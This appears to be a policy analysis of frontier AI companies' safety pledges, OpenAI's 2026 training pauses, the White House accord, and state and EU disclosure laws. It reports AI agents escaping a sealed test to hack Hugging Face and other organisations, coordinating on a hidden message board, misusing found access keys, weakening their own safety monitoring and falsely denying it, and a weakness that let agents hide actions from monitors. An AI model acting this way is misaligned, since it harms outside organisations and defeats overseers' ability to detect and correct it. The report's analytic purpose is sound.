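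Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI, and that several of the reviewers share its fears. Mistral complained that the index penalises open-weight developers, whose customers can add their own safety controls. The institute also acknowledges it could not verify what companies reported. These are good reasons not to read much into the difference between a C and a C+, but they matter less to the finding about pauses, because anyone can compare the old and new versions of a published policy.

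Anthropic's change attracted the most criticism because its original promise had been the strongest. Under early versions of its policy, the company had to pause if a model reached a threshold before the required safeguards were ready. Version 3.0, published in February 2026, removed that commitment and separated what Anthropic would do by itself from stricter measures it recommended for the whole industry. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes Anthropic as saying of the stricter measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." In return, the company promised regular reports on its models' risks, outside review of some of that work, and a public list of safety goals. According to its website, Anthropic had revised the policy four more times by July.

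Gallagher reports two reasons for the change. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, said the company could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who had helped to design the original policy, argued that if finding a dangerous capability would force the company to stop, its staff were under enormous pressure to find that the model lacked it. He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements under this pressure.

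His argument is serious, because a test is of little use if the testers have too much to lose if the model fails. Weakening the consequence of failing is one remedy, but another is to give the test to someone who loses nothing if the model fails, as governments do with drugs and aircraft.

Critics thought Anthropic's change would spread. One of the institute's reviewers said it had undermined safety frameworks "across the board", and the Future of Life Institute recommended that Anthropic reverse it. In July 2024, the researchers Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had predicted that companies would drop such policies once they became inconvenient, because the investors and chip suppliers they depend on to build frontier models would not tolerate restraint that reduced their returns. Anthropic's defenders could say that a promise the company no longer intended to keep was worth little, and that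 with the new version the public at least knew what to expect.

### Why a company hurries when its rival might not

A simple game shows how two companies can both abandon a promise they would both like to keep. Suppose companies A and B each choose whether to finish their safety work before releasing a model or to hurry. The table gives their hypothetical profits in billions of dollars.

| | B takes care | B hurries |
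|---|---|---|
| A takes care | A earns 10, B earns 10 | A earns 2, B earns 14 |
| A hurries | A earns 14, B earns 2 | A earns 5, B earns 5 |

If B takes care, A earns 14 by hurrying and 10 by taking care. If B hurries, A earns 5 by hurrying and 2 by taking care. A therefore does better by hurrying whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both hurry and earn 5 each, although they could each have earned 10 by both taking care. Explaining the danger to them would not solve the problem, because each may already know that both would be better off taking care.

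Hurrying earns a company $4 billion more than taking care if its rival takes care, and $3 billion more if its rival hurries, so an expected penalty of more than $4 billion for hurrying makes taking care the better choice in both cases.

The companies might also take care without a penalty. Suppose A promises to take care as long as B does, and to hurry if B hurries. If B believes this, it can no longer expect to earn 14. It will earn 10 if it takes care and 5 if it hurries, so it takes care.

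However, B has to believe the promise, and A will be tempted to break it once B has committed itself. The temptation is weaker if the companies expect to face the same choice with every new generation of models. A company that cheats gains 4 once and loses 5 in every later round, because its rival stops holding back. With these figures, a company does better by keeping its promise if there is always at least a 44 per cent chance that the race will continue for another round. If a company could hide its cheating for two rounds, the required chance would rise to 67 per cent. Outside checks therefore help companies keep such a promise even when nobody can fine them. But a company that thinks its next model will put it permanently ahead has little reason to care about later rounds.

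The reviewers criticised clauses that let a company relax its safeguards if rivals do. In the game, both companies stay careful partly because each is willing to respond if the other cheats. This works only if each also firmly promises to hold back while the other does, and the real clauses are much vaguer about that promise.

By mid-2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the option of a pause, and Google DeepMind's chief executive had said he would support one. According to the Future of Life Institute, all of these offers depended on well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, stopping at the same time on terms everyone could verify. None of the companies offered to pause first or defined what would trigger a pause. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, similarly interprets Anthropic's October share prospectus as saying that the company would admit outside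 evaluators on its own but slow down only if the rest of the industry did too.

The game leaves out the harm to everybody else. If both companies could earn 11 by hurrying together, neither would want an agreement, however dangerous hurrying was for the public. A matching promise would then be useless, and only outside pressure, such as a penalty, would make them take care. The real race also has more than two companies, and one that refuses to join can undermine an agreement among the rest.

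### Promises that companies kept

Companies have kept many of their promises, including some that took substantial work. In the study by Wang and colleagues, most of the eight companies that made sound or image models had adopted ways to mark the output, and the group averaged 84 per cent on that promise. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute, a government body, test their models. Both have also released models with stricter safeguards against biological weapons because their frameworks called for them.

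In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of finding ways around its own filters on chemical and biological weapons at least as well as all the outsiders in its reward programme combined. It built an automated system and compared the system's findings with those of programmes it had run between April and September. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* lists the goal as completed on 6 October, almost three months early. Anthropic judged its own success, but it had at least set a date and a standard that others could hold it to.

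These promises were easier to keep because none of them required a company to stop while its rivals carried on. A filter uses computing power and sometimes blocks legitimate biologists, but it lets the company sell a model it might otherwise have to withhold. Many of the companies that labelled images followed a shared industry standard, so labelling put none of them at much of a disadvantage. Good safeguards also protect a company from scandal.

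Responsible Care, too, seems to have worked better against accidents, which companies had their own reasons to prevent, than against pollution. This means voluntary promises by AI companies can probably lead to better filters and more testing, but are much less likely to lead to a long delay, which a company would need if it did not know how to make its next model safe.

### METR's inspection of Anthropic

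Chris Painter told Transformer in 2024, "Eventually we're going to need external assessments with teeth." Painter works for METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models. METR has since gained unusual access to Anthropic, beginning with drafts of a report on whether the company's models might sabotage its work. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covers that report.

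METR has been willing to disagree with Anthropic, its host. In May 2026, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February report on the risks of AI-assisted research did not adequately support its own conclusion. The report relied partly on a staff survey, which METR considered weak evidence because of its small sample and the way its questions were framed.

Anthropic's policy has a threshold for AI that greatly speeds up the development of better AI, which might leave too little time to make each new model safe. According to Zinner, the company can reach this threshold in two ways. It might build a model that could replace all its researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or it might "observe or expect" that its models will improve as much in one year as they otherwise would have in two, with AI plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the increase.

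METR's staff worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of two and a half people, and that METR interviewed Anthropic staff about fifteen times and studied internal data. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) adds that the evaluators saw test scores for unreleased models but did not ask to use those models, and that Anthropic could refuse individual requests.

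Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on tasks with clearly defined goals. The team would not have been surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times, and the same method gave 1.4 times when applied to all developers' models. The team's rough guess was that AI accounted for 80 per cent of the increase. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that the best internal model made them about twelve times as fast at their own work. But writing code faster does not shorten a training run, and many quick experiments fail.

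Outsiders cannot check most of these promises. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR's team found most informative. Anthropic said the removed details could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, its responsible scaling officer, acknowledged that the cuts made METR's work harder to check.

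Anthropic's reason is plausible, and publishing details of how to speed up AI development could be dangerous. But those details are also commercially valuable, and Anthropic, which benefited from keeping them secret, decided what to remove. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had made cuts, which readers might not otherwise have known, and to say whether the cuts affected its conclusions.

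The inspection revealed a difference between Anthropic's public and private estimates of the acceleration. In its public report in August, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. In the private version, according to Brinsa, it put the figure just below two and added that the company might plausibly have exceeded that. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private figures and thought the public version understated the acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

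On 10 November, five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based the decision on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. The announcement appeared in an amendment to its share prospectus, and Zinner found no separate notice in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. American securities law punishes companies that mislead investors, so Anthropic had a stronger reason to be candid in the prospectus than in a voluntary report.

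Acting on a forecast is sensible because the research is already finished by the time test scores show that progress has doubled. But a decision based on a forecast is harder to check. Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. Forecasts for future models were also among the material it had removed from METR's assessment.

Meeting the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop, either. Its policy instead contains a plan to record all critical development work, use AI to look for suspicious behaviour by staff and AI systems, improve security and test its models more thoroughly for hidden dangers. In the prospectus, the company said it was still "evaluating the implications".

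## OpenAI's training pauses and the White House accord of 2026

When the Future of Life Institute graded AI companies in July 2026, none had offered to pause development before its rivals did. Between July and September, OpenAI interrupted training twice, slowed work on one new model and postponed the release of another, though its rivals had not paused and no official had ordered it to. These decisions are the best recent evidence that an AI company can restrain itself, but they came after OpenAI's own agents (AI systems that carry out long computer tasks on their own) had broken into other organisations' systems.

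### The break-in and the first pause

In July, two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more advanced unreleased model, escaped from a closed test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. According to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026), the models were looking for material that would help them complete the test. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that they also hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name.

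Anthropic and Meta reported similar incidents that summer. According to ABC News, those two companies had given their models internet access, deliberately or by mistake, whereas OpenAI's models had escaped from a test that was supposed to be sealed.

News reports differ on whether OpenAI first paused in July or August, because the company stopped several kinds of work at different times.

| When (2026) | What OpenAI stopped or delayed | For how long |
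|---|---|---|
| July, straight after the break-in | Research runs in which its strongest models could execute code or might reach the internet | Some resumed fairly quickly, others only after changes |
| Between the break-in and 18 August | A stage of training for its latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
| From 7 August | Work on a new model, Astra, that did not meet stricter security rules | Much of it was still on hold on 18 August |
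| August | Its largest planned training run | Still on hold on 18 August |
| Late September | Training of its most capable models | Less than a week, until 1 October |
| 28 September | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | A later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in mid-November |

OpenAI announced the two-week pause on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company gave no starting date but described the pause in the past tense, so most or all of it took place before the announcement. The pause applied to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. Forlini reports that smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued. She calls it the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety. Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company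 also moved resources towards safety.

OpenAI used the time to isolate its test environments better and extend its monitoring. Previously it had closely monitored only the work it considered riskiest. Staff told a security conference on 5 August that for months before the break-in, the agents had been cooperating through a message board that employees did not know about. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told Forlini that keeping track of what agents do is "101 of agent monitoring".

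Under the new rules, automatic monitors watch every model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever OpenAI trains or tests it with access to tools. The monitors should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting a serious concern. Staff are then expected to stop the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. An agent could therefore keep running for an hour after the monitors detect a problem, which is a long time for software that can attack a network.

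OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing power needed for the work it covers. The new safeguards delayed OpenAI once, and they also put it at a continuing disadvantage because a less careful rival could save the money spent on that extra computing power.

### The promise about Astra

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for hacking in its safety framework. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that a model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a general goal. Earlier models had reached only the level below, "High".

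OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules, as it had committed to do in its framework, first published in 2023. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes a White House official as saying the company had "voluntarily informed" the government of the delay.

This is a better example of self-regulation than the two-week pause, because Astra had not attacked anybody. OpenAI had written a rule years before it needed one, tested the model against it and acted on an uncertain result. Holden Karnofsky had warned that such a rule would pressure a company's staff to find that a model lacked a dangerous ability, but OpenAI's staff did not wait for proof of one. Keeping the rule was not purely voluntary, however, because California by then required large developers to follow their published frameworks.

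The UK AI Security Institute later tested GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, with their safeguards switched off. It reported in December that both had taken over its hardest simulated company network without help, and said this supported OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both. The results count against any suspicion that OpenAI was advertising when it called its models too powerful.

OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra by 11 September, at most five weeks after the announcement. It had not published a release date beforehand, so outsiders cannot tell how long the release was delayed. There was no sign that OpenAI had lost customers because of the delay. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that demand for Astra was so heavy that the company stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan.

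### September: a second pause and a delayed model

On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that it was reviewing several incidents from the summer in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites. Hours later it announced that it had paused training again. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) presents the two announcements together, but OpenAI later said the more direct cause was that one of its research models had gained limited access to the internet in September. 凤凰网's *OpenAI恢复最强AI模型训练，但切断互联网防止意外* (2026), a Chinese article based on Bloomberg's reporting, adds that the model had connected to another company's chatbot.

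The second escape happened weeks after OpenAI had strengthened its defences. The August pause had therefore been too short, or OpenAI had spent it on the wrong problems. After July, OpenAI had reduced its training systems' connections to the outside world but kept some for routine purposes. When it later had its own agents test the remaining connections, they found weaknesses in almost all of them.

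OpenAI had said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". It resumed on 1 October, less than a week after announcing the pause, and restarted internal use of its most advanced models the same day, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. By then it had fixed the flaws its agents had found and cut off internet access during frontier training. It plans to keep that restriction until it considers its other safeguards strong enough.

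The public learned of all this only on 23 October, three weeks after training restarted. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI's tests also found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, whose developers then released a corrected version.

OpenAI itself decided that its condition for resuming had been met. Two independent evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, had examined its internal systems in a pilot review earlier in the year and found several weaknesses, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the evaluators it had since fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs. An outside check would have been stronger evidence than OpenAI's own confidence, though it might have lengthened the pause.

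On 28 September OpenAI also postponed GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised concerns. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, explains that the model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh this against the risk of unauthorised behaviour. The delay is a point in favour of trusting researchers' judgement, because their concerns held up a valuable product, whereas He Jiankui could ignore the advice of scientists who disapproved of his experiment.

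### How long outsiders waited to hear

In June an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not hear about it until September, according to the magazine Information Age. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

OpenAI may not have known about the June incident for some time, because its broad review of past agent activity began only after the July break-in. The delay therefore does not prove that OpenAI hid anything, but even an honest company cannot warn the people affected if it does not know what its agents have done. Fortune reported that by mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour, most of them from May or June. By late October the review had led OpenAI to notify more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity.

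Some of the American cases were mild. Agents assigned to collect public information used access keys they had found for Department of Education data, but obtained only public information. Others took freely available material from the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, and posted it elsewhere without being told to. Transluce, an independent evaluator, said agents that were apparently OpenAI's had also tried and failed to hack the Department of Education's website. OpenAI had not confirmed this when Condon reported it. He also quotes the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying the Hugging Face incident was still the most severe the company had seen.

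On 20 October OpenAI described two more recent cases, in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One then falsely denied having done so. According to ABC News, OpenAI said this could be "benign" over-persistence but admitted it had no satisfying explanation. The safeguards introduced in August rely heavily on monitoring. If an agent can weaken the monitors in the course of ordinary work, a company may believe a problem is under control when it can no longer detect it.

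OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing these reports, since it could more easily have kept quiet about mild incidents. Competitors with fewer published cases may have looked less hard for them. But most of what outsiders know about the incidents comes from OpenAI, the company responsible, and by 18 August it had still not published a full technical account of the Hugging Face break-in.

### Restraint without orders, but after harm

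OpenAI accepted delays and extra costs without an order from any government. Sceptics of regulation can reasonably say that it acted faster than Congress would have, since it stopped some work immediately after the July break-in. Its engineers also knew which systems needed repair, and an outside official would have had to ask them.

However, OpenAI's mistake had already harmed Hugging Face and other outsiders, who had no say in how the company tested its models. The biologists of 1974 put off their experiments before anybody had fallen ill, whereas OpenAI, like the nuclear operators after Three Mile Island, acted after an accident. Its decisions on Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra did follow test results, but both came after the company had learned from the break-in what its agents could do. Acting after a developer's first serious accident would be too late if that accident were a catastrophe.

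OpenAI also faced some government pressure. In June the government had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, and by August the White House was working out how to evaluate new ones before release. Lawmakers were calling for a slowdown. OpenAI may have paused partly to avoid stricter treatment. If it did, that could matter later, because in Short and Toffel's study of industrial plants, companies that promised to police themselves under an explicit threat were less likely to follow through.

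The pauses also provide little evidence of whether a company would stop for a long time. The first lasted two weeks and the second less than one, whereas about two months separated GPT-6 Astra from GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI also had commercial reasons to fix the problem, because few businesses would hire an agent that might attack somebody else's computers. In the game between two companies, each earns more by hurrying, but a short stop can be the profitable choice if carelessness also damages a company's own business. OpenAI has not faced the hard case, a danger that would take a year to fix while rivals caught up.

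Altman seemed to recognise the limits of acting alone. "We believe the entire field will have to coordinate on shared safety standards," he wrote on 18 August, adding that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime". Siddiqui reports that by 11 September Altman had told staff he might try to arrange a voluntary pause with rival companies. The pressure on him included resignations and public warnings from former researchers. The leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies had made new commitments on a slowdown by 14 September, when Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) gathered experts' reactions.

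When Anthropic dropped its own promise to pause in February, it had explained why it wanted others to join. It argued in its revised policy that the world might end up less safe if one developer stopped while less careful ones continued. The argument is reasonable for a long pause, which could give the least careful company the lead, but weaker for a two-week pause, which is too short for most rivals to catch up.

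President Donald Trump did not want to impose a slowdown, which left the companies to arrange their own restraint. That week he agreed with China's leader, Xi Jinping, to share information about AI dangers, but he told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was ahead of China.

### What six companies signed

On 29 September, four days after OpenAI's second pause became public, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. The title reflects an executive order issued the same day requiring federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The accord therefore covers today's frontier models, even though superintelligence usually means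 something far more capable.

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of protection that each company should have:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, both in training and in use. They cover hacking, biological and chemical dangers, and should keep models from entering other systems in unintended ways.
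2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. The two-page text says that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense, but it creates no legal requirements or penalties. Trump told reporters that the accord was "morally binding" and that AI companies should police themselves. An AI bill stalled in the Senate the same day.

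The accord improves on the promises the White House collected in 2023, which didn't assign anyone to check compliance. It also covers training, when the July break-in and the September escape occurred. A company that followed it in good faith would probably have noticed its agents' message board sooner.

Its weakness is that the later layers depend on the first. The auditor assesses whether a company's controls work, so a company with modest controls could pass. Certification of chemical companies' management systems had the same weakness. The layers are also less independent than they look. A board committee that learns about faults from the internal team and the auditor will usually miss whatever they miss. If each of the three had a separate 50 per cent chance of catching a fault, one fault in eight would escape them all, but if the committee caught nothing that the other two missed, one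 in four would escape.

A board committee may also find it hard to overrule the person who runs the company. At Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent, the founders hold most of the votes and can choose the directors. Nuclear operators' inspectors, by contrast, can turn to a regulator that can close a plant.

Two of the signatories, Anthropic and OpenAI, already used outside evaluators before the accord. Those evaluations show that companies can accept the kind of scrutiny the third layer calls for, but they did not result from the accord. The accord would bring real change if the other signatories admitted equally independent evaluators and let them publish their findings.

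### Three verdicts on self-policing

In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Juan Londoño (2026) of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, welcomes the voluntary approach. He discusses a text from the White House and leading AI companies that he calls the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which may be the accord or a related document. He considers it in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation, but finds that it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

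The case for such a standard is strongest while nobody knows which safeguards work. OpenAI changed its own rules between August and October as it discovered new weaknesses, so a detailed statute passed in August might have required outdated measures by the autumn. But a law could still set a firm goal, such as requiring companies to keep their agents out of other people's systems, and let engineers decide how to meet it.

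Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, is more critical. The month before, in an article on industry self-regulation, he had stressed that AI laboratories need to make decisions in the public interest. In *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, Wheeler (2026) objects that the accord leaves companies free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. His objection applies even to a well-meaning company. OpenAI decided how dangerous its models were, how long to stop and when it had done enough. The public had no part in these decisions, and the people at Hugging Face might have chosen a longer pause.

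Microsoft, which did not sign the accord, went further than either. Its *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026), published in December, cites the previous six months' "loss-of-control incidents" and calls for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release. It also proposes a discussion about banning the most dangerous capabilities. Companies seldom ask for licences, but these tests would apply mainly to other developers. Tests before release would also have come too late to prevent the July break-in, unless the government ran them before a company began using a model internally.

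### What employees fear about unreleased models

On 24 November Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. It said both companies had models far more powerful than those on sale and had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought they could solve the problem, while others wanted training to stop.

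"Many" is imprecise, and employees who talk to journalists may be more worried than their colleagues. But these employees know the models well and their careers depend on the companies' success, so their fears deserve more weight than those of a distant critic. Their concern also shows that worry does not always lead to action, since some of them thought training should stop and it had not.

Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. That would protect the public from customers who might misuse them, but not from accidents inside the companies. OpenAI said in response to the report that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold models back, and that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. The Hugging Face break-in supports that last point, since one of the two models involved had never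 been released.

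## Disclosure laws for AI developers in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union

A company can change a voluntary safety framework at any time. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have therefore passed laws that require the largest AI developers to manage their models' risks, usually through a policy that each developer writes itself. Officials can fine a developer that breaks its policy, but they have little control over the policy's contents. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus on this approach and lists similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

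### What California requires

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. A year later he signed its narrower successor, California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), which took effect in January 2026. It applies to "frontier models", which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (single calculations). Most of the duties fall on developers of such models that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue. A developer of that size must:

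1. publish a framework explaining how it tests for catastrophic risks, what safeguards it adds, how it protects model weights and how it manages the risks of using models internally
2. follow the framework, and publish its reasons within 30 days if it makes a material change
3. publish a report with each new frontier model that summarises the risk assessments and how far outsiders took part in them
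4. send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use, normally every three months
5. report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury

The law treats a risk as catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

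Companies may remove trade secrets and security details from the documents that California's SB 53 requires them to publish, but they must describe what they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. METR, by contrast, had to negotiate for the right to disclose that Anthropic had cut material from its assessment. The public can read the frameworks and model reports that SB 53 requires, whereas similar disclosures in the European Union go to regulators, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) points out.

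Only California's attorney general can sue for a penalty, which is capped at $1 million per violation. According to a California State Assembly analysis, late amendments lowered the cap from $10 million. They also limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm, a change that became important within a year.

### Whom the law protects for speaking out

Under California's SB 53, a developer may not punish a protected employee for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or her managers about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no rule. If she shows that her report contributed to her punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished her anyway. Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports and send monthly updates to anyone who uses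 it.

The whistleblower protections in California's AI law apply only to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) criticised late amendments for narrowing eligibility this way. Other staff can still rely on California's general whistleblower law if they report a violation. An engineer outside the safety team who learns of a dangerous but legal training run therefore has the least protection.

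The restriction could greatly reduce the chance that anyone reports a danger. Suppose again that 200 employees know of a danger and each has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one reports it is 87 per cent. If only 20 of them work on safety and the rest are too afraid to speak, the chance falls to 18 per cent.

### New York and Illinois

New York enacted its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025. The first version differed markedly from California's law, but amendments signed in March 2026 aligned the two, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Illinois followed in July with SB 315.

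| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | SB 53 | RAISE Act | SB 315 |
| Signed | September 2025 | December 2025, amended March 2026 | July 2026 |
| Models covered | More than 10²⁶ operations | Same | Same |
| Revenue at which the strictest duties apply | More than $500 million | Same | Same |
| Published safety framework | Required | Required | Required |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Required from 2028 |

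New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and allows fines of up to $3 million for a repeated violation. The largest difference between the three state laws is the audit that Illinois requires. Dunne (2026) notes in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* that no other American jurisdiction requires one. But developers now release new models every few months, so several generations will appear before the first compulsory audit.

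Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* reports that OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill after opposing similar ones. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, OpenAI described the spread of matching state laws as "reverse federalism", in which a few large states in effect set a national standard. A company that operates everywhere may well prefer three similar laws to fifty different ones. OpenAI's support also suggests that it did not expect these duties to restrict it much.

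### The European Union's rules

The European Union's AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. Developers of models already on sale by then have until August 2027 to comply. Every developer that sells a general-purpose model in the EU must keep technical documentation, have a policy for obeying copyright law and publish a summary of its training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce the risks they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

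The EU presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. A developer can rebut the presumption by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as carrying systemic risk, based on its capabilities.

A code of practice published in July 2025 explains how developers can meet these duties. It requires signatories whose models pose systemic risk to write a safety framework, and asks them to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) explains that the code limits systemic risk to four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

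Signing the code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed it. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Both companies must still obey the Act and find their own way to prove that they do.

During the first year the Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, test a model itself, and order a developer to restrict or withdraw one. It can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to postpone the Act's rules on high-risk uses of AI, such as sorting job applications, but it kept the August 2026 date for general-purpose models. By December 2026 the Commission had held these powers for only four months,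 too short a time to judge whether it would use them against a large American company.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public dispute over California's law, SB 53, arose within six weeks of its taking effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it rated "High" for hacking ability. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards meant to stop such models from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The Midas Project, a watchdog, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without them. If so, OpenAI would also have broken the law, because SB 53 requires companies to follow their own frameworks.

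According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework, but admitted that the wording was "ambiguous". OpenAI said the extra safeguards were necessary only if a model had high hacking ability and could also work alone for long periods. Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, notes that OpenAI also said it had no robust way to measure such autonomy. If so, the company had tied its safeguards to a condition it could not reliably detect. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler read the framework and found no ambiguity.

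The attorney general's office would not comment on the case or say whether it was investigating. Prosecutors often decline to discuss possible cases, but developers learned nothing about how strictly the state would read their frameworks. SB 53 excuses a misleading statement if it was reasonable and made in good faith. It has no such exception for a company that fails to follow its framework, so a court would have to decide what OpenAI's framework required.

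Before 2026, a company that broke its framework risked only embarrassment. Under the law, OpenAI had to defend its reading of a sentence in its framework on legal grounds. This gives it a reason to write the next version more clearly, but a lawyer who wants to avoid similar disputes could also weaken the sentence.

### Why OpenAI did not have to report the break-in

OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, half a year after California's SB 53 took effect. The state said the attack did not meet the law's threshold for reporting, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the public learned of the attack because OpenAI chose to disclose it.

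The definition of a critical safety incident explains this result. The law has four categories:

- Somebody steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights without permission, and a person dies or suffers injury.
- A catastrophic risk actually causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or suffers injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Tests designed to provoke such behaviour do not count.

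OpenAI had lost control of its models, but nobody was hurt. The late amendments limited some categories of reportable incident to those that caused actual harm, so they probably excluded the incidents that were most important to report. Reports of near misses give officials time to act before a catastrophe happens.

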